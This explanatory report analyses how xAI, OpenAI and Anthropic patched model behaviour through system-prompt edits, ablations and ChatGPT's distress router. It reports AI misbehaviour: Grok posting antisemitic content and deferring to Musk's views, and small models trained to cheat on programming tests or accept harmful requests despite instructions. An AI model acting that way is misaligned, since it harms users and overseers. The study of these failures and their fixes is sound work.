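The published line about politically incorrect claims went live about 31 hours before the code update. This gap could support xAI's explanation that the update was responsible, since the worst posts date from July 8 and something new may have happened in between. But users had been testing Grok since Musk's announcement, and some got milder answers of the same kind. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* (Belanger, 2025) describes an answer that "Jewish executives" dominated the major film studios. If any such answers came before Monday night, the code update cannot explain them.

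xAI deleted the published line on the night of the incident but did not include it in its list of harmful passages. Perhaps someone suspected the line and later ablations ruled it out. xAI has not published the ablation results or said whether it tested the published line and the appended text both separately and together. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the appended text caused the posts by itself or only in combination with the published line, which already encouraged provocative claims.

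Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of the published prompts and could not find the sentence about offending people who are politically correct. However, the appended text's passage about being "extremely skeptical" matches the May 16 prompt almost word for word. This supports xAI's claim that the text was an old set of instructions, though xAI had published only part of them.

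Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation fits the passages about tone and engagement fairly well. It fits less well with the posts that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes, some of which contained Nazi references that no user had asked for.

xAI's evidence suggests that the instructions triggered the behavior, but a few lines can only bring out such posts if the model is already capable of writing them. I would therefore not take "independent of the underlying language model" to mean that the weights were irrelevant. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, since language models are first trained on unfiltered online text.

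### The line that came back

xAI's prompt repository records each edit as a "commit", which shows the lines added and removed. Press reports on those commits give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| May 16 | xAI publishes the X bot's prompt, including the "extremely skeptical" passage |
| July 6 | xAI rewrites it and permits "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated |
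| July 8, evening | xAI removes that permission and keeps other recent changes |
| By July 11 | The prompt for Grok 4, a new model, contains a similar permission |
| After the apology | An updated prompt permits such claims if "empirical evidence" supports them |
| July 15 | xAI adds instructions about independent analysis and Grok's identity |

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after it had removed the line from the older bot. By Friday, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) had found wording in Grok 4's prompt that allowed politically incorrect statements with good support. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found the permission again in the prompts that xAI updated after the incident, now with the condition that the evidence be empirical rather than anecdotal.

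Reports on July 15 contradict each other. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* describes the permission as gone, while MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes it from GitHub after the fix. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI brought it back that day by restoring an earlier prompt. xAI kept separate prompt files for different versions of Grok, so the reporters may have read different ones. In any case, xAI's removal of the line on July 8 was not a lasting decision against it.

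In the days after xAI restored the line, there was no outbreak comparable to the posts of July 8. This is consistent with xAI's diagnosis, since the posts should have returned if the published permission had been enough to cause them. The evidence is only modest, because xAI had also removed the appended text and begun to block hate speech. In a separate test of old Grok prompts, The New York Times did find that such edits moved the model's political answers to the right.

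### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 soon showed a new fault that no instruction in its system prompt called for. When users raised subjects such as abortion, immigration or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it often searched X for Musk's posts before answering. It did not do this for questions about mangoes, an uncontroversial subject. When asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict, for example, it searched for posts "from:elonmusk" that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.

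Willison guessed that the model was drawing an inference from who owned it, and xAI later gave a similar explanation. According to the company, Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was xAI's product and should look for what xAI or Musk had said. Grok 4 also searched the web when users asked for its surname, since it had none, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had deleted the instructions behind the original posts, but the posts had already become a widely shared joke that a new model with a different prompt could find and repeat.

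On July 13, xAI noted in the prompt that a fix to the underlying model was in progress. Two days later, it patched the prompt rather than wait for that fix. Willison (2025) quotes the new lines, which required answers to come from "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching in those cases. It later added "even when asked" to this instruction, presumably because users could get around the first version by requesting a search.

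xAI added the patch six days after releasing the model, and part of it remained well after the emergency. *Don't Change My View*, a September 2025 paper on ideological bias in language models, prints a Grok 4 prompt that still instructs the model to represent "the identity you already know" and to reject any vulgar earlier posts by Grok in search results. xAI may have retrained the model by then and kept the lines as a precaution. But nobody outside the company could tell whether the model would still misbehave without them, which makes such lines risky to remove.

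### Changes after July 2025

Much less public information is available about Grok's prompt reversals after July 2025, and no later case through late 2026 has a publicly confirmed instruction, start time and reversal. Grok's behavior did change during this period, but the causes are less clear.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) reports the best-measured case. In the study, chatbots rated the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument presented as evolutionary biology, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between October 27 and November 3, 2025, Grok 4 on the web gave scores from 10 to 92, averaging 33. Between November 8 and 11, its scores averaged 71 and barely varied. Grok 4 through the API averaged 24.8 in both periods.

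On November 7, Musk had shared a post that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's prompts. The company published no explanation, and Scarso and colleagues call the change a silent patch. A prompt edit would explain why only the web version changed, since API customers do not normally get the app's prompt. But xAI was also quietly testing Grok 4.1 on live traffic from November 1 to 14, so some web users may have been talking to a different model.

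Three months later, the web version's scores had swung the other way. Grok 4.1 Fast, by then the default, returned a zero with no explanation in 13 of 15 runs, but still averaged 75 through the API. This looks more like a malfunction than a corrected judgment, since the versions of Grok that reason before answering gave moderate scores with explanations. The lower score alone doesn't show that the reversal succeeded.

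### Fixed in minutes, broken in minutes

Prompt edits take effect quickly, which is useful in an emergency but risky when an edit is careless or malicious. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek (2025) that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

Grok's record supports the argument that a system prompt can be fixed quickly, but suggests that it can be broken even faster. In May, one edit in the middle of the night filled Grok's replies with a conspiracy theory. The repair also needed only an edit, which can take minutes, but people first had to notice the fault and trace it to its source. In February, the tracing was easy because Grok displayed the offending sentence. In July, xAI had to test a whole block of instructions to find the harmful ones, and it turned the bot off in the meantime.

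Review, limits on who may edit, and publication are the usual proposals for making system prompt changes less risky while keeping them fast. xAI promised versions of all three in May, but they did not prevent the July incident less than eight weeks later.

Review and access controls may have worked against unauthorized edits, since there is no public evidence of another one after May. But the July 6 line was evidently a deliberate change, made after Musk publicly promised to alter Grok's answers. A reviewer who shared the company's aim would have had no obvious reason to stop it. The appended instructions got in through a code update, so a rule covering only edits to the prompt file would have missed them. xAI said it normally tests the bot's full behavior before releasing changes, including against the kinds of users found on X. Either it skipped those tests for this update or they failed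 to detect the problem.

Monitoring was not much more effective. The July update went live at 11 p.m., and xAI reported that it saw bad responses the next morning but did not switch off replies until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. A team on duty around the clock, with the authority to turn the bot off, should have been able to act sooner.

Publishing system prompts has worked better, but with mixed results. Users caught the February instruction because they could get Grok to reveal it. In July, The Verge reported the "politically incorrect" line on Monday, a day before the worst posts. That gave xAI a public warning, which OpenAI's users did not have in April. The warning had little effect because xAI wanted the line there, and the text xAI later blamed was not on GitHub.

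There were other gaps in what xAI published. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that outsiders learned the instructions for characters such as a conspiracy theorist only because Grok's website exposed them. Willison pointed out that xAI was updating its repository by hand, and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. This would keep the published file consistent with the prompt xAI means to deploy. To catch a fault like July's, though, xAI would have to publish, or at least check, the complete text the model receives, including what the surrounding code adds.

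More review also slows emergency fixes, which removes some of the advantage of using a prompt. A company could reduce the delay by letting staff restore a recently tested prompt immediately while requiring tests for any new wording. This policy would have allowed the quick reversals in February and May, but it would not have helped much in July, because restoring the previous prompt file would have left the appended instructions in place.

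## Two 2026 cases of prompt fixes with side effects or deeper causes

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each explained an instruction they had added to a programming assistant's prompt to correct a habit of the model. OpenAI had told GPT-5.5 not to talk about goblins, and Anthropic had told Claude to write less. Both habits were in the models' weights, unlike the faults xAI caused by adding bad lines to Grok's prompt. OpenAI's instruction did not remove the habit from the weights, and Anthropic's made Claude worse at programming.

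### Where the goblins came from

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

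After GPT-5.4 came out, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and a second analysis connected them to "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

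A playful prompt might produce playful metaphors without any fault in training. To check whether training contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

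That still left the third of mentions that came from outside Nerdy. OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers generated with the Nerdy prompt, but it found that during training the frequency of the two words rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. This transfer is possible because the model uses the same weights with every system prompt.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit further. Companies often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. The reward made the model mention goblins more often, some of those answers became examples, and training on them made it more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

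OpenAI has not published how much of the spread came from direct transfer and how much from the reused data. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that the reused data could matter a great deal. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins. When they did this only under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the models mentioned goblins more often with that prompt than with others, by about 62 percentage points. Across three persona prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and 0.4% with others. But when the models had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68%.

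Goblin-filled examples in general fine-tuning data could have served as that first stage. Direct transfer is also plausible, since Zhao and colleagues found in a separate reinforcement learning experiment that a model that learned a trick for cheating on programming tests under one prompt used it about as often under others.

They also tested a way to contain such habits during training. While the model learns under one prompt, an added penalty discourages changes in how it answers with no system prompt, *s*<sub>0</sub>:

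*L*(*θ*) = *L*<sub>task</sub>(*θ*) + E<sub>*u*</sub>[*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*<sub>0</sub>(· | *s*<sub>0</sub>, *u*) ‖ *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(· | *s*<sub>0</sub>, *u*))]

Here *L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary training objective, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the model before training, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. The penalty reduced this to 4.5%, while the habit remained strong under the training prompt. But a provider has to apply the method before the habit spreads, so it could not have quickly repaired a finished model.

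### Why GPT-5.5 needed an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Because this was a prompt change, it could at most lower the rate of mentions in former Nerdy conversations to the rate in other conversations. By OpenAI's figures, that would have left about a third of the mentions.

The company also removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words. These changes could help only models trained with them, and GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

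Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt. Users found the text in late April in a file that OpenAI had posted on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* gives the wording as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals", with an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. The prompt contains the sentence twice. Banning all animals prevents the model from switching to another creature, but it also rules out metaphors that nobody had complained about.

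As a joke, OpenAI published a command for Codex users who wanted the goblins back. It copies the stored instructions, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts GPT-5.5 with the rest. This can undo the patch only because the patch changed the instructions and not the model's weights.

Some people were already using those weights without the patch. Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such instruction. It posted a chart of creature words across GPT models to confirm the habit. Gizmodo also reports that a Google employee searched his chats with agents running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate program, and found that at least one had used "goblin" several times in a day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction.

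### How well the goblin ban worked

No one has published a measurement of Codex with and without the instruction. The closest is *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post about an hour of informal testing. The tester asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, short questions ten times each, first with no system prompt and then with the full Codex prompt. When asked for a favorite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the Codex prompt and never with it.

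But GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI wrote the ban for, never mentioned a goblin with or without the prompt, even in a question about fantasy and adventure, so the ban had nothing to suppress. The habit probably appears more in long or playful conversations than in one-word answers. When asked for a creature starting with "G", GPT-5.4 went from no goblins to three after the tester added the Codex prompt. The ban's mention of goblins may have made that answer more likely, but ten runs are too few to tell. The tester also compared a whole prompt with no prompt, so even GPT-5.2's change may have come from some other line.

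Zhao and colleagues included OpenAI's ban among the prompts they tested on their goblin models, but they report only the average over all the prompts. They do give separate figures for more serious behaviors. After they trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them without a system prompt and 26.2% with one that told it to refuse. The original model had accepted none. In the cheating experiment, an instruction not to cheat did not help. The trained model cheated on 53.6% of tasks with the instruction and 41.8% with no system prompt. These were small models, and GPT-5.5 probably follows instructions better. Still, a provider would have to measure how well a ban suppresses a trained habit, and the result could differ a lot between habits.

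OpenAI has not said publicly whether GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 still needed the line. If its diagnosis was right, models trained without the reward and the contaminated examples should use these words far less. OpenAI could test this by removing the line and counting how often the words appear.

### Anthropic's length limit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, works through a task by reading files and running commands. Between these actions, known as tool calls, the model writes short notes to the user. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot. Anthropic says this made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens, so the company tried to reduce it through training, product changes and the system prompt.

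One addition to the prompt limited text "between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. By then, engineers were already investigating complaints about Claude Code. They ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits in the April 20 release.

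Anthropic does not explain why the limit did harm. One likely reason is that a language model chooses each token based on the text before it, so a note about what it has found, or why it ruled out an approach, can help it several steps later. The 25-word limit may have cut some of those notes along with the padding.

Anthropic introduced the limit because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but Claude Code also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

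### How line-by-line ablation works

Anthropic found the harmful line through ablation, the method xAI had used on Grok's instructions in July 2025. If *E*(*s*) is the model's score on an evaluation with the full prompt *s*, the effect of line *i* is

Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = *E*(*s*) − *E*(*s* without line *i*).

A negative value means the model does better without the line. xAI was looking for lines that made Grok write obviously hateful posts, which are much easier to notice than a slightly lower success rate at programming.

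In a hypothetical evaluation of 500 programming tasks on which a model succeeds 70% of the time, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.9 percentage points, so a 3-point drop could easily be chance. Reducing the error to one point would take about 4,200 tasks. Engineers can reduce it by comparing results task by task, but they also have to repeat the work for many prompt lines, models and evaluations, and some of those comparisons will show drops by chance. Anthropic has not published the size of its evaluation or the margin of error, but two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

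Prompt lines can also interact. Anthropic says the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line at a time measures each line's effect only when all the others are present. If two lines both ask for brevity, deleting one may change nothing, even though deleting both would. A 40-line prompt has 780 pairs of lines, so developers are unlikely to test them all.

### Why the complaints were hard to trace

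The length limit was the last of three changes that made Claude Code worse that spring.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Users of all three affected models |

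The second change was meant to save money and time. Anthropic stores the processed text of a conversation so that the next request is cheaper. That copy would be gone after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to delete the model's older reasoning before processing the conversation again. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also forced the system to process text again, which probably used up customers' allowances faster.

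Between March 26 and April 7, a user could have had both of the first two problems, one of them or neither. Restoring the higher reasoning effort on April 7 would not have satisfied people whose sessions were still losing their reasoning. The length limit came just six days after the April 10 fix. To Anthropic, the reports looked like a broad, inconsistent decline and were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

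An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

So the four days it took to remove the length limit are not a good estimate of how long such a fault usually lasts, because engineers were already looking for a problem and had begun to test individual lines. If the limit had gone out in February, it might have lasted as long as the other faults. Removing the limit was simple, though Claude Code users received the change as part of a new version of the program.

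All three changes affected the product and not the underlying models, so companies that used Claude through the API were unaffected. In the goblin case, API customers were worse off, because Codex users had the patch while customers who called GPT-5.5 from their own programs got the unpatched model.

Some observers suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power and notes that Anthropic's API had recently been available only 98.95% of the time. On April 16, the day the length limit went live, Anthropic denied making changes in order to redirect computing resources to other projects, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Less reasoning and shorter answers save computing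 power, but they also reduce waiting times, which was Anthropic's stated reason for lowering the effort setting.

### The new controls

Anthropic promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep running ablations. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It also added guidance to CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that Claude Code reads, so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model. If a change might reduce intelligence, Anthropic will also monitor it for a soak period before going further, and release it gradually. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

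The per-model evaluations look like the most useful of these, since Anthropic found the fault once it ran a broader set. A soak period is less certain to have helped, because the length limit had already gone through weeks of internal use and one programmer would not notice a 3% drop in a day's work. A gradual rollout would at least have limited the number of people affected and given Anthropic a group to compare them with.

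These checks slow prompt edits, which matters little for a limit on wordiness but could matter a lot in an emergency. Anthropic reserves the longest checks for changes that could reduce the model's intelligence, but someone has to recognize those changes in advance. Anthropic had a clue in this case because it knew that the extra text helped the model with hard problems.

### How temporary instructions come and go

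Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompts. But for some models, it publishes several dated versions of the core prompt used in Claude's chat apps, so outsiders can see that some instructions were added and removed.

Some prompt fixes are needed only until a model has newer training data. Opus 4.6's prompt stated that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that Anthropic had dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose knowledge runs to January 2026. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a similar notice in Opus 5's prompt about US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two models in June.

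It is harder to predict when a style instruction can be removed. Opus 4.6's prompt told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic removed this instruction for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. The ban is also missing from the revised October and November prompts in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page for that model. However, Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the same ban appeared in September in the prompt for a newer model, Fable 5.1. This time Anthropic added the reason that the words "come off as disingenuous".

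In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) calls the line a "hot fix" and guesses that either the habit was hard to train out or someone reported it too late. A late report would resemble the case of GPT-5.5's goblins. Either way, a company that deletes a patch because one model no longer needs it may have to restore it for a later model.

Anthropic also adds instructions to models long after releasing them. By October 30, Opus 4.7's prompt had a section on medicines for children that was not there in April. It tells Claude to check the product's label, and not to give a dose from memory if it can't find the label. Opus 4.7 was by then an older model that Anthropic kept for people who preferred it, and retraining it for one rule would hardly have been practical. Anthropic can also give the same text to several models. According to Willison (2025), it added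 a passage on responding to rude users to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on November 19, 2025, and the Opus 4.5 prompt also had the passage. The length limit in Claude Code shows the risk of sharing instructions across models.

Old instructions can cause problems when a new model follows them differently. Breunig thinks a rule against bullet points is partly why Fable 5 and Opus 5 packed list-like fragments into dense paragraphs. Fable 5.1's prompt relaxes that rule. It also replaces suggested numbers of searches for easy and hard questions with "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig suspects Claude had been taking the numbers too literally. Both explanations are guesses from the text of the prompts, but the length limit was also a numerical rule, and it did damage.

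The published prompts rarely show why an instruction disappeared. Fable 5.1's prompt omits an instruction in Fable 5's that Claude should not encourage people to keep talking to it. Anthropic may have trained the behavior into the weights, or found that the rule made conversations end abruptly. Breunig also raises the less flattering possibility that the rule led people to use Claude less.

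## Routing sensitive conversations to a different model

Routing affects only the messages a provider identifies as risky, whereas a system prompt patch applies to every conversation, including the many in which the fault would never have appeared. In September 2025, when paying customers could still choose GPT-4o, OpenAI began routing users who seemed to be in distress to a different model. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* connects the new safeguard to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT helped a teenager take his own life.

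### How a message reached another model

On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking would answer when its system detected signs of "acute distress", whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast and slow models, so OpenAI could add distress as another reason to switch.

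By late September, OpenAI was testing the system on live conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Together with the earlier announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. The user sends a message, and the router classifies it in the context of the conversation.
2. If the router finds nothing sensitive, the selected model answers as usual.
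3. If the message touches on a sensitive or emotional topic, a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 meant for such topics may answer instead, in the same chat.
4. The router decides again for the next message, so the selected model can return at once.

ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. Turley mentioned no other notice.

On October 3, OpenAI changed which model received flagged messages. It had retrained GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, to recognize distress, and said the model now handled these questions as well as GPT-5 Thinking. Flagged messages therefore went to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or GPT-5 Auto, the setting that chooses between fast and slow answers. Because the improvement was in the model's weights, people already using GPT-5 Instant got it even if the router missed their message, while people who had picked GPT-4o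 still depended on the router.

### What users inferred from telemetry

OpenAI's September 2 post gave acute distress as its example, while Turley's statement covered any "sensitive and emotional topics". Neither specified the threshold for switching models. Some users tried to work it out from telemetry, the technical data that accompanies ChatGPT's replies.

In the most detailed attempt to document this routing, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges. The data listed "gpt-5-chat-safety" as the source of some answers to prompts meant for GPT-5. Many of these prompts were harmless, such as a friendly remark to "Nexus", the persona Lex had given the model. Lex also compared two requests to shorten the previous reply. ChatGPT did not switch models for "Distil that last reply for me", but it did for "That's amazing, Nexus.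 Distil it now for me."

The telemetry is good evidence that a switch happened, but much weaker evidence for Lex's explanation that the router policed emotional relationships with the model, because the two requests came at different points in a conversation and the second added both praise and a name. All 48 exchanges also reflect one person's style of chatting, so they can't show how often ordinary users were rerouted.

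The Decoder reports that users also found a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to answer prompts that might be requests for something illegal. OpenAI's announcements mention neither name.

### Evidence that the receiving model was better

OpenAI published its main evidence on October 27, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and compared the new GPT-5 Instant with earlier models. Automated graders also checked whether answers from the August and October versions of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's written guidelines, using more than 1,000 hard conversations in each of three areas.

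| Area | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Answers reviewed | Compliant answers, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% fewer | 677 | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 630 | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% fewer | 507 | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most relevant to routing because they compare the model that received flagged messages with one that users were being switched from. They support the switch, though less strongly than the automated scores. On these hard cases, the new model still gave undesired answers about half as often as GPT-4o, or somewhat more. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 80% to 49% or from 20% to 12%. Two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Clinicians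 from the same network had also written ideal answers for OpenAI, so the ratings weren't fully independent of the company's idea of a good response.

The automated scores show how much the receiving model's version matters. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August model, the default version of GPT-5 Instant, complied in only 27% of the mental health cases. OpenAI had chosen cases that its models handled badly, so this was not the ordinary success rate. Still, it would not have been safe to assume that any version of GPT-5 was a suitable replacement for GPT-4o in these conversations. OpenAI has published no comparable scores for the models that received flagged messages before October 3.

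OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common in real traffic in the first two areas and about 80% less common in the third. For suicide and self-harm, it attributed the fall to both the new model and additional safeguards. None of these figures isolates the effect of routing. In the structured tests, the new model received every conversation, whereas in ChatGPT the classifier first had to flag the conversation for routing.

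### The classifier's errors

OpenAI has not published how often the router misses a sensitive message or diverts a harmless one, and outsiders could not test this at scale. In a footnote to its October report, the company says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

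Sensitive conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some messages fall into more than one group, so the three groups together make up at most 0.09% of messages.

Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 messages are sensitive, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. These error rates are invented.

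| | Routed | Left with the selected model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The share of routed messages that really are sensitive, called precision, is

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the share of all messages that are sensitive, *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. Here the precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. Roughly eleven of every twelve diverted messages are false alarms, even though the classifier judges 99% of ordinary messages correctly. For half of the diversions to be right, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

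The provider can also set the classifier to flag more messages. If it then caught 95% of sensitive messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would catch 50 more sensitive messages and divert 9,990 more harmless ones, or about 200 for each additional sensitive message caught. This may still be worthwhile if the diverted users get competent answers and the alternative is a bad answer to someone in crisis. OpenAI makes a similar tradeoff when it estimates users' ages. According to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), people whose age it cannot estimate confidently get the under-18 version of ChatGPT.

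Because the router classifies each message separately, false alarms add up over a long chat. If a harmless message has a 1% chance of triggering the router, and the errors are independent, a chat of 50 such messages has a 40% chance of being rerouted at least once. In practice the errors are probably concentrated among certain users. Someone who writes emotionally or plays a dark role-playing game might trigger the router constantly, while most people never notice it. Misses may be concentrated too, so a person who expresses despair only indirectly could go undetected for a whole conversation.

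Whether a routing decision is an error also depends on what the router is meant to detect. Lex's friendly remark to Nexus is a false alarm if the router is meant to detect acute distress, but might be a correct detection if it is meant to detect emotional topics. A more accurate classifier would not settle a disagreement about which conversations OpenAI should reroute.

### The users' objections

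According to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, many paying subscribers were furious because they had chosen a particular model, could not disable the router, and often could not tell when it had acted. One called the model menu "basically UI theater". In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, another user complained that the substitution changed the tone and intensity of creative or emotional conversations. That user had seen answers labeled "GPT-5 used", so at least some switches were visible.

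Turley replied that switches were temporary and applied to single messages, and he compared them to the existing practice of sending hard questions to reasoning models. He wrote that the aim was to give answers that matched OpenAI's Model Spec, but he did not offer users a way to opt out in the statement.

Complaints continued in November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. Users who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 reported answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini" after they complained about work or described violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. They asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn the router off. The company said it had a lot of feedback to work on.

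The Reddit commenters were unusually engaged users, so the thread does not show how the wider public felt. But their objection to the lack of notice is hard to rebut. A label would have told people which model was answering and still allowed the switch. It might have made a distressed person feel singled out, though tactful wording could reduce that risk.

The case for an opt-out is weaker. OpenAI was partly worried about people who were strongly attached to a model, who would be among the most likely to insist on keeping it. An opt-out for adults would have respected their choice but removed the safeguard for some of the people it was meant to protect.

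### What routing leaves in place

Routing leaves the original model unchanged. In the worked example, the selected model still answers 989,110 messages, including the 100 sensitive ones that the classifier missed. If that model is GPT-4o, it has the same tendency to agree with users in all of them. OpenAI announced the router only for ChatGPT, and other companies could still use GPT-4o through the API when ChatGPT dropped it in February 2026.

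Switching back after a single message can be risky too. Someone might describe feeling hopeless, receive a careful answer from GPT-5, and then ask a practical-sounding question about a medicine. If the router doesn't flag the second message as sensitive, GPT-4o answers it. How likely this is depends on how heavily the router weights earlier messages, which OpenAI has not explained.

A switch may also disrupt the conversation. The receiving model continues another model's chat in a different tone, perhaps just when the user most wants consistency. The first model then resumes with the other's answer in the history. Some users in November said that ChatGPT was losing context more often, but they could not show that the router was responsible. OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in hard, long conversations, but did not say whether those tests included handovers between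 models.

### Moving the repair into the default model

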